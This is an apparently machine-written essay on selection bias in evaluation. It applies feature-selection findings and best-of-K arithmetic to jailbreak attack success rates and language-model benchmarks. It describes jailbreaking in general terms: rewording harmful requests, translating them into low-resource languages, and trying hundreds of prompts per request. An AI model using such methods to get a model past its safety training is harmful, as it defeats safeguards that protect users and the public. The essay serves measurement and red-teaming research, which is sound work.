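# Selection bias when a search picks the strongest red-team or safety-evaluation result on the same data

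## How a search can inflate the score it reports

In the evaluation of predictive models, selection bias arises when someone scores many candidates on one dataset, picks the one with the best score, and uses that score to predict how it will do on new data. The prediction tends to be too high because a top score usually reflects luck as well as ability, and the luck doesn't carry over. Auction theorists and geneticists have long studied this effect as the winner's curse. In the 1990s and 2000s, statisticians and computer scientists measured it in feature selection, the task of choosing which measurements a program should use to make its predictions (say, which few genes out of several thousand).

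People who test language models now run similar searches. Some try many prompts, or many versions of the software around a model, on one benchmark and publish the best result. Others try many attacks on a model's safety training and publish the strongest.

### Configurations, items and scores

A configuration is one candidate that a search can choose. In the gene studies, it is a subset of genes together with a classifier, a program that sorts tissue samples into classes such as tumour and normal. With language models, it may be a prompt template, an attack prompt, a set of decoding settings (which control how randomly the model picks its next word) or a scaffold (a program that gives the model tools and feeds results back to it). An item is one unit of test data, such as a tissue sample, a benchmark task or a harmful request.

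Running a configuration on an item gives a result, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the configuration's score is the average over the items. A template that solves 62 of 100 tasks scores 62%. This is an estimate of its true score, the average it would reach over an endless supply of items of the same kind, which nobody ever observes. The estimate depends partly on which hundred tasks were in the test, and often also on chance in the model's answers, because a language model may answer the same task differently on two runs.

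The search set is the set of items a search uses to choose a configuration, and a configuration's score on those items is its search score. The report set is a separate set of items used only to score the final choice. A held-out score is a score on data that played no part in the choice. The budget is the number of configurations or attempts the search may use. Selection bias is the expected gap between the chosen configuration's search score and its true score on new data.

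Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, describe how tuning a language model system on a benchmark makes the benchmark items, which were meant to measure performance, part of the search that determines what gets reported. They also point out that a published best score is ambiguous. It might describe the candidate that happened to look best on one sample, or the performance to expect on fresh data after running the whole tuning procedure again. A reader cannot call a score too high without knowing its target quantity, the true value the author meant it to estimate.

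### Red-teaming and the attack success rate

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. With language models, this is mostly jailbreaking, in which testers reword a harmful request or change the model's settings until a model that would normally refuse complies. Testers once did this mainly to collect examples of failures, but increasingly they also report the attack success rate (ASR).

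Measuring an ASR requires a judge to decide whether each response counts as a success. The judge can be a panel of experts, a few lines of code that look for certain phrases, or a second language model with written criteria. All of these make mistakes, so an ASR is strictly the rate at which the judge labels responses as successes.

An attack success rate also needs a rule for counting attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rate is in practice the share of goals met, where each goal is one harmful request, and not the share of attacks that succeed, as the name suggests. Under one-shot counting, the tester makes one attempt per request. Under best-of-many counting, a request counts as a success if any of its attempts works. Suppose each attempt on some request has a 1% chance of succeeding. One-shot counting will nearly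 always record a failure. With 392 attempts, the number in one jailbreaking study that the paper examined, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The model is equally safe in both cases, but the first rate measures how often a single attempt works and the second measures how often at least one of many does.

### One generation of a genetic search

Trying every configuration is often impossible, so searches test only some of them. A genetic search chooses which to test using a process modeled on natural selection. For example, Lecocke and Hess (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Univariate and Genetic Algorithm-Based Feature Selection*, used a genetic search to pick small sets of genes for telling two classes of tissue apart.

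1. Start with a population of random configurations. Lecocke and Hess used 1,000 gene subsets, all of one fixed size.
2. Score every configuration on the search set. Their score measured how far apart the two classes of tissue lay on the chosen genes.
3. Select. High-scoring subsets have a better chance of surviving to become parents, and the search drops the weakest.
4. Recombine. Two parents exchange parts, so that a subset with genes A, B and C and another with D, E and F might produce a child with A, B and F.
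5. Mutate. With a small probability, the search swaps a gene in a child for a random one from the full pool, which stops the population from becoming too uniform too early.
6. Treat the children as the new population and return to the scoring step.

Lecocke and Hess ran this search for 250 generations, repeated the run ten times and kept the best subset. One run involves up to 250,000 scorings, though many are repeats once the population has settled on a few good subsets. Their datasets held between 50 and 102 tissue samples. Every scoring used the same few dozen samples, and at every generation the search favoured the subsets that scored well on them, whatever the reason.

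The same procedure works on a prompt template, with sentences in place of genes and a language model to write the mutations. Many current systems use a simpler version that keeps a single configuration, proposes changes to it and accepts a change if the score goes up. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied such loops, in which small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. In each generation the model wrote four new versions, and the loop adopted the best of them if it beat the current one on a fixed search set. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out items, which the loop had never used for selection. With a search set of 16 items, the final search score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the held-out score. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

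### Wrappers and cross-validation

A wrapper is a feature-selection method that scores each subset of features by the accuracy of a classifier trained on it. In the standard account, Kohavi and John's *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (1997), the search treats the learning program as a black box that takes a subset of features and returns an estimate of accuracy. The researcher then trains a classifier on the winning subset and tests it on data the search never used. (Lecocke and Hess's genetic search was not strictly a wrapper, because it scored subsets with a distance measure that was faster to compute than the classifier's accuracy.) The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. *Machine Learning for Automatic Prediction of the Quality of Electrophysiological Recordings* describes an exhaustive wrapper over only 16 features, which had 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 subsets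 to score and needed days of computing for the middle sizes. A search over prompt templates on a benchmark is effectively a wrapper too, with the language model as the black box and usually no training.

A wrapper typically estimates accuracy by cross-validation, a way of testing on unseen data when there is too little data to set any aside. The researcher divides the samples into, say, ten equal parts, trains the classifier on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been used once for testing. The estimate is the average of the ten results. This works well for a classifier fixed in advance. But if the researcher computes the estimate for thousands of feature subsets and reports the highest, that figure can be too high, because the same samples were used to choose the winning subset, even though no classifier was tested on samples it had trained on. *Understanding predictive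 information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) makes the general point that cross-validation gives a roughly unbiased estimate for a given model but a biased one for a model it helped select, and that this bias is small with few candidates and possibly severe with very many.

### Twenty coins

If someone tosses twenty fair coins ten times each and reports only the coin with the most heads, that coin will have landed heads 7.9 times on average. In about two out of three repetitions, it will have landed heads eight or more times. Someone who saw only the report would conclude that the coin lands heads nearly 80% of the time, but because it is fair, ten more tosses would give about five heads. In the terms above, each coin is a configuration and each toss is an item. The search score is 79%, the true score is 50%, and the selection bias is 29 points.

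The counts are correct, and each one alone is a good estimate for its coin. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) observe in *SOTA or Luck?* that the same is true of public rankings of language models, where each model's score is unbiased for that model and bias appears only when someone selects the highest score. An error bar computed as if the top-scoring model were the only one entered does not account for this bias.

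Justin Domke's course notes *Cross Validation* use coins in the same way to show how the size of the bias depends on the number of coins and tosses. With a single coin there is no choice, so there is no bias. More coins increase the bias because there are more chances for one of them to land heads unusually often. Among a thousand fair coins tossed ten times each, it is more likely than not that at least one lands heads every time. More tosses per coin reduce the bias. If each of the twenty coins gets a hundred tosses, the winner averages about 59 heads, and the bias falls from 29 points to about 9.

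The bias also depends on how much the coins really differ. If one coin lands heads 90% of the time and all the others 10%, the better coin will almost always win without needing luck, so its score needs little correction. The bias tends to be worst when the coins are close to one another, which is also when a ranking is least informative. Even when the bias is large, the coin with the most heads is still the sensible bet if the coins differ, but its score is misleading.

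### Overfitting, selection and a change of data

A configuration can score well in a test and do worse afterwards for several reasons, and people often call all of them overfitting.

Ordinary overfitting happens during training. A classifier with enough freedom can memorise its sixty training samples, quirks included, and label them all correctly while doing poorly on any others. Testing it on samples it did not train on corrects for this, but selection on the test data can still inflate the score. If forty prompt templates are compared on a benchmark that the model never saw in training, no template has learned anything from the benchmark, yet the best of the forty will still tend to have a flattering score, for the same reason as the best of the twenty coins. Lecocke and Hess measured the two errors separately. They called the error from training and scoring on the same data "optimism bias",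 and the error from choosing genes and scoring on the same data "selection bias".

A change of data is a separate problem, because it can lower a score even without a search. A team might test one safety filter on requests in English and release it to users who write in Portuguese. If the filter works less well in Portuguese, testing it on new English requests would not reveal that.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), a study that built a new test set for a much-used collection of photographs, offers a way to do the bookkeeping. Write S for the old test set and D for the whole population of data behind it, and S′ and D′ for the new test set and its population. Then, for any one model,

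score on S − score on S′ = (score on S − score on D) + (score on D − score on D′) + (score on D′ − score on S′).

The first bracket is the "adaptivity gap", and its expected value for a winner chosen on S is the selection bias. The middle bracket is the effect of a change in the kind of data. The last is sampling error in the new test set, which was about one percentage point either way with 10,000 new photographs. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applied the same decomposition to programs that answer questions about a text.

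The brackets need to be tracked separately because a fall in the total doesn't show which of them changed. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) compared image classifiers on an old, heavily reused test set and on a new one built to resemble it. Accuracy was significantly lower on the new set, which the study attributed to a small change in the data. Years of reuse are a less likely explanation. If the best models had won by fitting the old test, their lead over the older ones should have shrunk on the new set, but it was, if anything, larger. Attributing a disappointing result to selection therefore requires comparing the search score with a score on new items of the same kind, using the same judge and the same rule for counting attempts.

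### The question for red-teaming and benchmarks

Researchers have made that comparison many times in feature selection. Kohavi and Sommerfield (1995), in *Feature Subset Selection Using the Wrapper Method*, ran a wrapper on purely random data, where no feature could predict anything, and its accuracy estimate was 26% too optimistic. Red-team and benchmark searches also try many configurations on a limited set of items and report the maximum, but they differ in ways that could shrink the bias or change its meaning. A red-team search may pick a separate prompt for each request instead of one prompt for all of them, and a tester who only wants to prove that a failure is possible is not forecasting a rate. So it is an open question, to be settled case by case, whether the strongest red-team or benchmark result has the same bias, how large the bias is, and which held-out test or statistical correction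 would remove it.

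## How large the bias is, and what feature-selection studies found

If all the configurations in a search are equally good, simple arithmetic gives the size of the selection bias from the number of configurations, the number of items used to score them, and the correlation between their scores. The feature-selection experiments show how well that arithmetic holds when configurations differ in quality and the search is more complicated.

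### The best of K equally good configurations

Suppose K configurations all have the same true success rate p, and a search scores each of them on n items. The scores scatter around p, and the typical size of the scatter is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With a few dozen items or more, the scatter roughly follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. Each score is then about p plus the standard error times a random draw from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The configuration with the highest draw wins. If m(K) is the average value of the highest of K draws, then

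expected search score of the winner ≈ p + SE × m(K).

Since every configuration has the true rate p, the whole of the second term is selection bias.

If a search tests 200 configurations on 100 items and each has a true success rate of 20%, the standard error of each score is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The highest of 200 standard normal draws averages about 2.75, so the winner's expected search score is 20 + 2.75 × 4 = 31%. (An exact calculation with whole-number counts gives about half a point more.) In about 98% of such searches, the winner succeeds on at least 29 of the 100 items. The usual 95% confidence interval around a score of 31 out of 100 runs from about 22% to 40%, which excludes the true rate of 20%.

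The table below gives the winner's expected search score for other budgets, always with a true rate of 20%.

| Configurations (K) | m(K) | 100 items | 100 items, scores correlated at 0.5 | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 26.2% | 24.4% | 21.9% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 29.0% | 26.4% | 22.8% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 31.0% | 27.8% | 23.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 33.0% | 29.2% | 24.1% |
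| 10,000 | 3.85 | 35.4% | 30.9% | 24.9% |

The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations. Going from 200 to 10,000 adds only 4.4 points on a 100-item test. The first ten configurations already produce more than half the bias of 200, so a tester who tried only ten prompts still has a substantially biased result. Adding items reduces the bias much more than trying fewer configurations does. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, and the best of 200 configurations scores about 23.5%.

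The correlated column is usually closer to real searches. Configurations normally run on the same items, and two similar prompts succeed and fail on many of the same ones. If the search set is easy by chance, all the scores go up together. This shared luck is as likely to lower scores as to raise them, so on average it adds nothing to the top score. The bias comes only from luck that the configurations don't share. If r is the correlation between any two scores, the unshared part has a standard deviation of SE × √(1 − r), and the bias becomes SE × √(1 − r) × m(K). With r = 0.5, the best of 200 configurations on 100 items scores about 28%.

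Correlation also makes it easier to tell which of two configurations is better. In *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size*, Kuncheva, Matthews and colleagues (2020) calculated how many items it takes to detect, at the 5% significance level, that a feature giving 85% accuracy is better than one giving 80%. It takes about 446 if the two features succeed independently, but only 77 if the weaker one is right only on items where the stronger one is right too. Many gene datasets had fewer than 77 samples and thousands of genes to choose from.

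Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give a simpler argument that doesn't assume a bell curve. If K equally good settings each have an even chance of getting an error estimate below their true error, and the estimates are independent, the chance that the lowest estimate is below the true error is 1 − (1/2)^K. That is 97% for five settings and 99.9% for ten.

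### When configurations differ in merit

The formula for equal configurations gives an upper limit on the bias, because the winner can't have had more luck than the luckiest configuration in the search. The bias reaches that limit only if true differences between configurations have no effect on which one wins. As with unequal coins, the bias shrinks when configurations differ greatly, because the luckiest one usually isn't good enough to win.

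Suppose the true rates of the 200 configurations follow a bell curve around 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same as the standard error. On average, the winner then scores about 35.5% and has a true rate of about 28%. The bias has fallen from 11 points to just under 8, and the search has found a configuration about 8 points better than the average one, so a search can work well and still overstate its result. The winning score alone doesn't show how much of the lead comes from a higher true rate, but the spread of all 200 scores helps estimate this, and some statistical corrections use it.

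### Choosing features before cross-validating

Most of the experiments come from cancer research with microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. The studies usually had fewer than a hundred samples. They reported error rates, so in this literature selection bias makes the best error rate too low.

Around 2000, several groups reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours with almost no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two of the datasets behind these reports. One had 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal tissues) with 2,000 genes each. The other had 72 samples of two kinds of leukaemia with 7,129 genes each. Ambroise and McLachlan used forward selection, which starts with no genes and repeatedly adds the gene that most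 reduces the classifier's cross-validated error. On the colon data, this error reached its minimum of 6.5% with three genes.

The search had chosen those three genes using all 62 samples, including every sample later used for testing. Ambroise and McLachlan then ran a ten-fold cross-validation that repeated the gene selection in each round, using only that round's training samples. The error estimate rose to about 15% for subsets of more than seven genes. On the leukaemia data, it rose from 0% to about 5%. The leukaemia classes are easier to separate, so chance patterns in the data had less effect on the estimate.

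They also checked the correction against fresh samples. In 50 random splits of the colon data into halves, they selected genes on one half and tested the classifier on the other. They used a different classifier for this check, and a search that worked down from the full set of genes. The lowest test error for any subset size was 17.5%, with 26 genes. The ten-fold estimate with repeated selection was close to the test error.

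Splitting the data after the selection doesn't remove the bias. Ambroise and McLachlan describe an earlier study that chose genes on all the samples and then divided them into training and test sets 200 times. With 95% of the colon samples used for training, three genes gave an average test error of 10.7%, still well under 15%. The test sets weren't independent, because the study had already used their samples to choose the genes.

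Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2018), in *On feature selection protocols for very low-sample-size data*, repeated the comparison on 24 datasets, with three selection methods and five classifiers. They gave each search only ten samples per class and used the rest to measure the true accuracy. One method picks features that are related to the class but not to one another, and sets the number of features automatically. On the colon data, averaged over the five classifiers, cross-validation after this selection estimated the accuracy at 86.1%, but the accuracy on the remaining samples was 62.6%. When they repeated the selection in every round of cross-validation, the estimate was 65.8%.

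The bias varied widely between datasets. On lung samples from smokers, the usual procedure predicted 86.8%, but the true figure was 54.0%. On object photographs with 20 classes, the prediction was slightly too low. The photograph search had 200 training items (ten for each class), ten times as many as the colon search, and its classes were easier to tell apart. The mistake was still common in 2017. Of 17 recent feature-selection papers that Kuncheva and Rodríguez picked blindly, six had made the mistake and four didn't give enough detail to tell.

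### Picking the lowest of many cross-validated errors

Repeating the feature selection in every round doesn't protect against choices that a researcher makes after seeing the cross-validated results. Another of the methods that Kuncheva and Rodríguez tested only ranks the features, so someone must decide how many to keep. They tried 28 subset sizes, from one feature to 100, repeating the ranking properly in every round, and then chose the size with the highest cross-validated accuracy. On the colon data that accuracy was 75.5%, while the true accuracy was 64.3%. No test sample had influenced the ranking used to classify it, and each of the 28 estimates was reasonable on its own, so most of the remaining 11-point gap probably came from choosing the highest.

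A study can make either of these errors without the other. Selecting features on all the data biases even a single cross-validation, because the test samples have influenced the classifier. Picking the lowest of many cross-validated errors is the same problem as in the twenty-coin example, so the best-of-K formula describes it directly.

Varma and Simon isolated the bias with simulated data. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 in each class, and 6,000 "genes" that were random numbers, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate on new samples. On each of at least 1,000 such datasets, they tuned a shrunken centroid classifier, which assigns a sample to the class with the most similar average profile. They computed the ten-fold cross-validated error for a range of values of the setting that controls how many genes the classifier uses, and kept the lowest. This lowest error averaged 37.8%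 and was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. The tuned classifiers were wrong half the time on 20,000 new samples.

Varma and Simon also tested a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples on each side. They tuned two settings and selected three genes afresh in every round. The lowest error averaged 41.7%. According to the abstract, it fell below 30% in 38% of the datasets, but the figure in the results table is 22.2%. The table's figure is more plausible, since the bias exceeded 20 points in 25.3% of the datasets in the same table. With either figure, tuning two settings made random numbers look informative in a large share of the datasets.

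Boulesteix and Strobl, in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009), studied a less formal kind of search, in which a researcher tries many standard methods and reports the one that works best. They created 124 variants by combining ten classification methods with different numbers of genes, ways of ranking genes and settings. They tested each variant on the 62 colon samples and on 102 prostate samples, about half of them cancerous, using five-fold cross-validation with the gene selection inside each round.

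On the real data, the best variant had an error of 11% for colon and about 6% for prostate. Boulesteix and Strobl then shuffled the class labels 20 times for each dataset. Shuffling kept the real correlations among the genes but removed any relationship between the genes and the labels.

| Shuffled labels | Typical variant | Best of 124 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 43% | 31% |
| Prostate | 52% | 41% |

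The figures are medians. Selection may explain less than the full 12-point difference in the colon data. A classifier that always answers "tumour" is wrong on only 35% of those samples, so some variants probably did well on the shuffled data by favouring the larger class, which is a real but useless advantage. The prostate comparison is cleaner because its classes are nearly equal in size. For 124 independent scores on 102 items, the best-of-K formula predicts a bias of about 13 points. The observed difference was 11, which fits scores that are somewhat correlated.

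Most of the bias came from choosing among the ten methods. With a single way of ranking genes, a fixed number of genes and only a few settings left to vary, the best result on shuffled colon data was already 34%. Allowing all the other choices to vary lowered it by only three more points.

Boulesteix and Strobl also reran the 124 variants on random subsets containing 60% to 95% of the real samples. Classifiers normally get worse with less training data, but the lowest error stayed at about 12–13% for colon and 5–6% for prostate at every subset size. Each variant's error did rise on average, but it also became noisier, which increased how much the lowest of the 124 errors benefited from luck. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so someone who saw only the lowest error would have concluded that the missing samples made no difference.

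### Nested cross-validation

Treating every step that depends on the data as part of training, including choosing features, tuning settings and picking a winner, fixes both errors. A test sample must stay out of all these steps. Nested cross-validation keeps it out by using two loops, one inside the other.

1. Set one part of the data aside as the outer test part.
2. On the rest, run the whole search, including its own inner cross-validation to compare configurations, and pick a winner.
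3. Train the winner on the same remaining data and score it on the outer test part.
4. Repeat until every part has been the outer test part once, and average the outer scores.

The inner scores still have selection bias, but nobody reports them. They serve only to pick the winner of each round.

Varma and Simon tried nested cross-validation on their shrunken centroid classifier. They left out one of the 40 samples, tuned the classifier on the other 39 with ten-fold cross-validation, tested it on the omitted sample, and repeated this for each sample. On the random data, the average error estimate rose from 37.8% without nesting to 54.2% with it, and the true error was 50.0%. For the support vector machine, they used data with a real signal, in which 10 of the 6,000 genes differed between the classes. The nested estimate was 35.3%, and the true error was 32.0%.

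Both estimates are a little too pessimistic. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples when the final classifier has 40. That is plausible for the data with a signal, but it can't explain the result on random numbers, where the true error is 50% regardless of sample size. A more likely cause there is that removing one sample from two equal classes leaves its class one smaller than the other, which can tilt the classifier towards the other class. Kuncheva and Rodríguez's results seem to show a stronger case of the same effect. On one two-class dataset, leaving out one sample at a time gave an estimated accuracy of 35.2%, when the true accuracy was 49.7%. Leaving out larger groups with both classes equally represented avoids this imbalance.

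The nested estimate measures the performance of the search procedure, and only indirectly that of the configuration finally used, because each outer round may pick a different winner. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that with thousands of genes, the subsets from different rounds will usually share only a few genes with the one chosen on all the data. The usual practice is to run the search once more on all the data, keep that winner, and report the nested estimate as the performance to expect from a winner found this way. Boulesteix and Strobl were more cautious about letting the rounds choose between entirely different classification methods, because an average over such different winners is hard to interpret and takes a lot of computation. They preferred a test on untouched data whenever the sample was large enough, and suggested roughly 150 samples or more.

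Nested cross-validation doesn't remove ordinary sampling error either. With 40 samples and a true error of 50%, even an unbiased estimate has a standard error of about 8 points. And if a researcher runs the nested procedure for several searches and reports the best result, choosing among the searches introduces selection bias again.

The correct form of cross-validation has two opposite names in this literature. Ambroise and McLachlan call it "external" because the testing happens outside the selection, while Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, call it "internal" because the selection happens inside each round of testing.

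### Genetic searches and harder searching

Lecocke and Hess compared their genetic search with a much simpler method that scores each gene separately by how strongly it differs between the classes and selects the top scorers. They used six datasets, three classifiers and subsets of up to 25 genes. For each combination, they measured selection bias as the cross-validated error when selection was repeated in every round, minus the error when selection was done once on all the data. The bias averaged about 8 percentage points for the genetic search and 3 for the simpler method.

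With the selection repeated in every round, the two methods performed equally well, with average errors of 14.6% for the genetic search and 14.2% for the simple ranking. Subtracting the biases shows that a researcher who did not repeat the selection would have seen errors of roughly 7% for the genetic search and 11% for the ranking. The genetic search would have looked clearly better, but only because of selection bias. It had plenty of freedom to find accidental patterns. In nearly every subset of ten or more genes that it chose, at least 60% of the genes were outside the top 100 on the simple ranking, so they looked useful only in combination.

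The genetic search behind the 8-point bias optimised a distance between the classes rather than the classifier's own error, so the figure doesn't directly measure what happens when a genetic search maximises the score it reports. The bias arose indirectly, because genes that happened to separate these particular samples also made them easier to classify. A genetic wrapper would optimise the error itself and could exploit chance variation in it more directly, but Lecocke and Hess didn't test one.

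Cunningham and Loughrey (2005), in *Overfitting in Wrapper-Based Feature Subset Selection*, found that the more subsets a wrapper search visits, the more likely it is to end with one that has high internal accuracy but does poorly on new data. They then built a genetic search that stops early, and it found subsets that did better on new data. In a companion report, *Using Early-Stopping to Avoid Overfitting in Wrapper-Based Feature Selection Employing Stochastic Search*, Loughrey and Cunningham (2005) showed the same overfitting in genetic search and simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse configuration to avoid getting stuck.

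The right K for a search of this kind is hard to determine. Many of the subsets it scores are repeats or close relatives of earlier ones, which suggests a K well below the number of scorings. But child subsets inherit some of the chance error that raised their parents' scores, as well as some of the merit, so the search can reach a score more inflated by chance than the same number of random draws would. The best-of-K formula gives a rough idea of the bias's size, but only new data or a nested procedure can measure it.

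Cawley and Talbot give the most general account of why this happens. Any score from a limited sample would vary from one sample to another, and a search with enough freedom will pick configurations that scored well partly by chance. A very noisy score may therefore lead to a bad choice even if it is correct on average. A score that is too low by the same amount for every configuration still picks the right one.

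They demonstrated this on 1,000 simulated datasets of 64 samples, tuning a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validated error. The cross-validated error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the tuning began to fit chance patterns in the sample. So a long search can not only inflate its score but also end with a configuration worse than one it had already found.

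Extra freedom had the same effect on real data. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard datasets. One version had a single setting for how sensitive it was to differences between samples, and the other had a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version could match the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a heart disease dataset, it had the better cross-validated score, but its error on new data was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. The flexible version was significantly better on only one of the 13 datasets.

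The bias is much smaller when a search has little freedom and plenty of data. Cawley and Talbot also tuned the simple version, which had two settings, once on all the data and then cross-validated it with those settings fixed. This underestimated the error on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.2 percentage points compared with tuning afresh in every round. Most of these datasets had several hundred samples or more. The bias was still often as large as the difference between competing classifiers.

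The bias also doesn't affect all classifiers equally. A popular shortcut at the time was to tune a classifier on the first five of a dataset's 100 training sets and use the median settings for all 100. Cawley and Talbot tested this shortcut on two classifiers. The bias differed significantly between them on five of the 13 datasets, each time in favour of the same one. On the heart data, it lowered that classifier's measured error by 1.0 point and the other's by 0.3. A comparison can therefore be unfair even if every classifier is tuned by the same flawed procedure, because those with the noisiest tuning gain the most from it.

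## Deciding what the strongest result is meant to show

The feature-selection studies were all about how well the chosen classifier would do on new samples. Red-teamers sometimes ask the same question about a prompt, but they also use their strongest results to support other claims, and selection doesn't bias all of those claims.

Suppose a tester tries 200 prompts on each of 100 harmful requests. The best prompt works on 31 of the requests, and for 74 of the requests, at least one prompt works. The tester could then make any of four claims.

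| Claim | Result in the example | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | One confirmed harmful response | None |
| This prompt succeeds at a given rate | 31% | Makes the rate too high |
| This search succeeds at a given rate within its budget | 74% | None, if a real attacker could run the same search and recognise success, and nobody tuned the search on the reported requests |
| No attack does better than this | At most 74% | Pushes the figure up, while untested attacks may make it far too low |

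Published studies often leave the choice unclear. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that two well-known jailbreaking studies both report a "Top-1" success rate but define it differently. One counts a request as a success if any of the attacks works on it, which would give 74% in the example. The other computes a success rate for each prompt template and reports the highest, which would give 31%.

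### A failure exists

If a model gives working instructions for something it should refuse even once, it is capable of doing so, however many prompts the tester tried. The number of tries does matter for judging how hard the failure is to find. Chouldechova and colleagues call using red-teaming to show that a failure is possible an "existence proof", and they exempt it from most of their criticism of success rates.

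Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers the odds that some method of attack can get a certain harmful output from the model. If a test has a probability ε of reporting a successful attack that isn't real, a reproduced success multiplies those odds by 1/ε, which is 20 when ε is 5%. A clean result barely changes the odds, because the test would probably have missed a rare success anyway.

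However, ε has to cover the whole search. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm in a search that produces 5,000 harmless responses is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A flagged response from that search is almost no evidence of a failure until someone reads it.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the success rate can depend on the judge. They sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to the small open model Llama 2 7B and collected 100 responses to each. One judge counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so all 50 requests succeeded. A second judge, a language model with written criteria, counted 50% of the requests as successes. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

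The gap was even wider for attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. Across three models, these succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase-matching judge and 2.7% according to the language-model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is not a harmful answer. They had no human labels for the full set, so they couldn't calculate either judge's error rate.

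*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, found that many took their criteria for success from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt without stating them. If a result is meant to show only that a failure can occur, a person can settle that by reading the flagged response against a stated definition of success. Running the prompt again then shows whether the failure recurs.

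### One prompt succeeds at a given rate

The best prompt's 31% has the same selection bias as the best gene subset's accuracy. As the earlier calculation showed, it could come from 200 prompts that all have a true rate of 20%. The bias is upward, which can be proved in a few lines.

Take a pool of configurations fixed before anyone scores them. Each has a true rate, and each search score is correct on average for its configuration. The winner is the configuration with the highest search score. Then

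expected true rate of the winner ≤ highest true rate in the pool ≤ expected search score of the winner.

1. Call the configuration with the highest true rate B. The winner comes from the same pool, so its true rate can never be higher than B's. This gives the left-hand inequality.
2. The winner has the highest search score, so its search score is never lower than B's. On average, B's search score equals its true rate, because B's identity doesn't depend on the scores. The winner's average search score is therefore at least B's true rate, which gives the right-hand inequality.

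The proof doesn't require independent scores, so it holds when every configuration runs on the same items, but the pool of configurations must be fixed in advance. A genetic search uses earlier scores to decide which configurations to create, so the best configuration it tests may depend on luck in those scores. The left-hand inequality still holds, but the right-hand one is no longer guaranteed, even though luck carried over from earlier scores usually raises the top score.

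Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves both halves as statements about estimating the true best. The top search score is too high on average unless the best configuration always gets the top score. A held-out score for the winner is too low on average unless the winner is always one of the best configurations. (Van Hasselt gives Varma and Simon's nested error estimate of 54.2% as an example of this second bias. That can't be right, because no setting was better than another on their random data.)

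For most kinds of data, no method of estimating the true best is unbiased in every case. But the two biased estimates are useful together because, on average, one is too high and the other too low. The held-out score is safer for comparisons. If it beats a baseline, van Hasselt argues, the tester can be more confident that a well-chosen configuration really does better.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured both gaps for a 7-billion-parameter language model. They ran it in eight configurations, which differed in temperature (a decoding setting that controls randomness), whether the prompt included worked examples, and whether it asked for step-by-step reasoning. They scored all eight on 4,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and treated those scores as the true rates. Then they drew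 64 questions at random, picked the configuration that did best on them, and repeated this 20,000 times.

The top search score averaged 3.09 percentage points above the best configuration's true accuracy, and the winner's true accuracy averaged 0.44 points below that same figure. On average, then, the search chose a configuration close to the best but overstated its accuracy by about 3.5 points, which is the selection bias. The paper's discussion describes the 3.09 points as the gap to the winner's own accuracy, but its definitions make it the gap to the best configuration's.

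The results were much worse when each configuration had its own eight questions instead of sharing all 64. The top score was then 18.87 points above the true best score, and the winner's true score was 2.54 points below it. Sharing the questions required eight times as many model runs, so this comparison applies when questions are scarce and extra runs are easy to do.

### A search succeeds at a given rate within its budget

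The 74% figure is the share of the 100 requests for which at least one of the 200 prompts worked. Someone who wants one particular harmful answer can try all 200 prompts and use whichever works, even if it fails on other requests. Trying many prompts and picking a successful one is therefore part of the attack being measured. If the 100 requests are a random sample of the requests that matter, 74% is an ordinary estimate with a standard error of about 4 points.

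The estimate becomes too high if the tester tuned the search on the same requests used to report the result. If the tester built twenty versions of the search program, ran them all on these 100 requests and reported the most successful one, the best-of-K bias would return, with each version counting as one configuration. The same applies if the tester wrote or chose the 200 prompts because they worked on these requests. Chouldechova and colleagues call success rates "in-sample" when attacks are developed and scored on the same requests, and "transfer" when the two sets of requests are separate.

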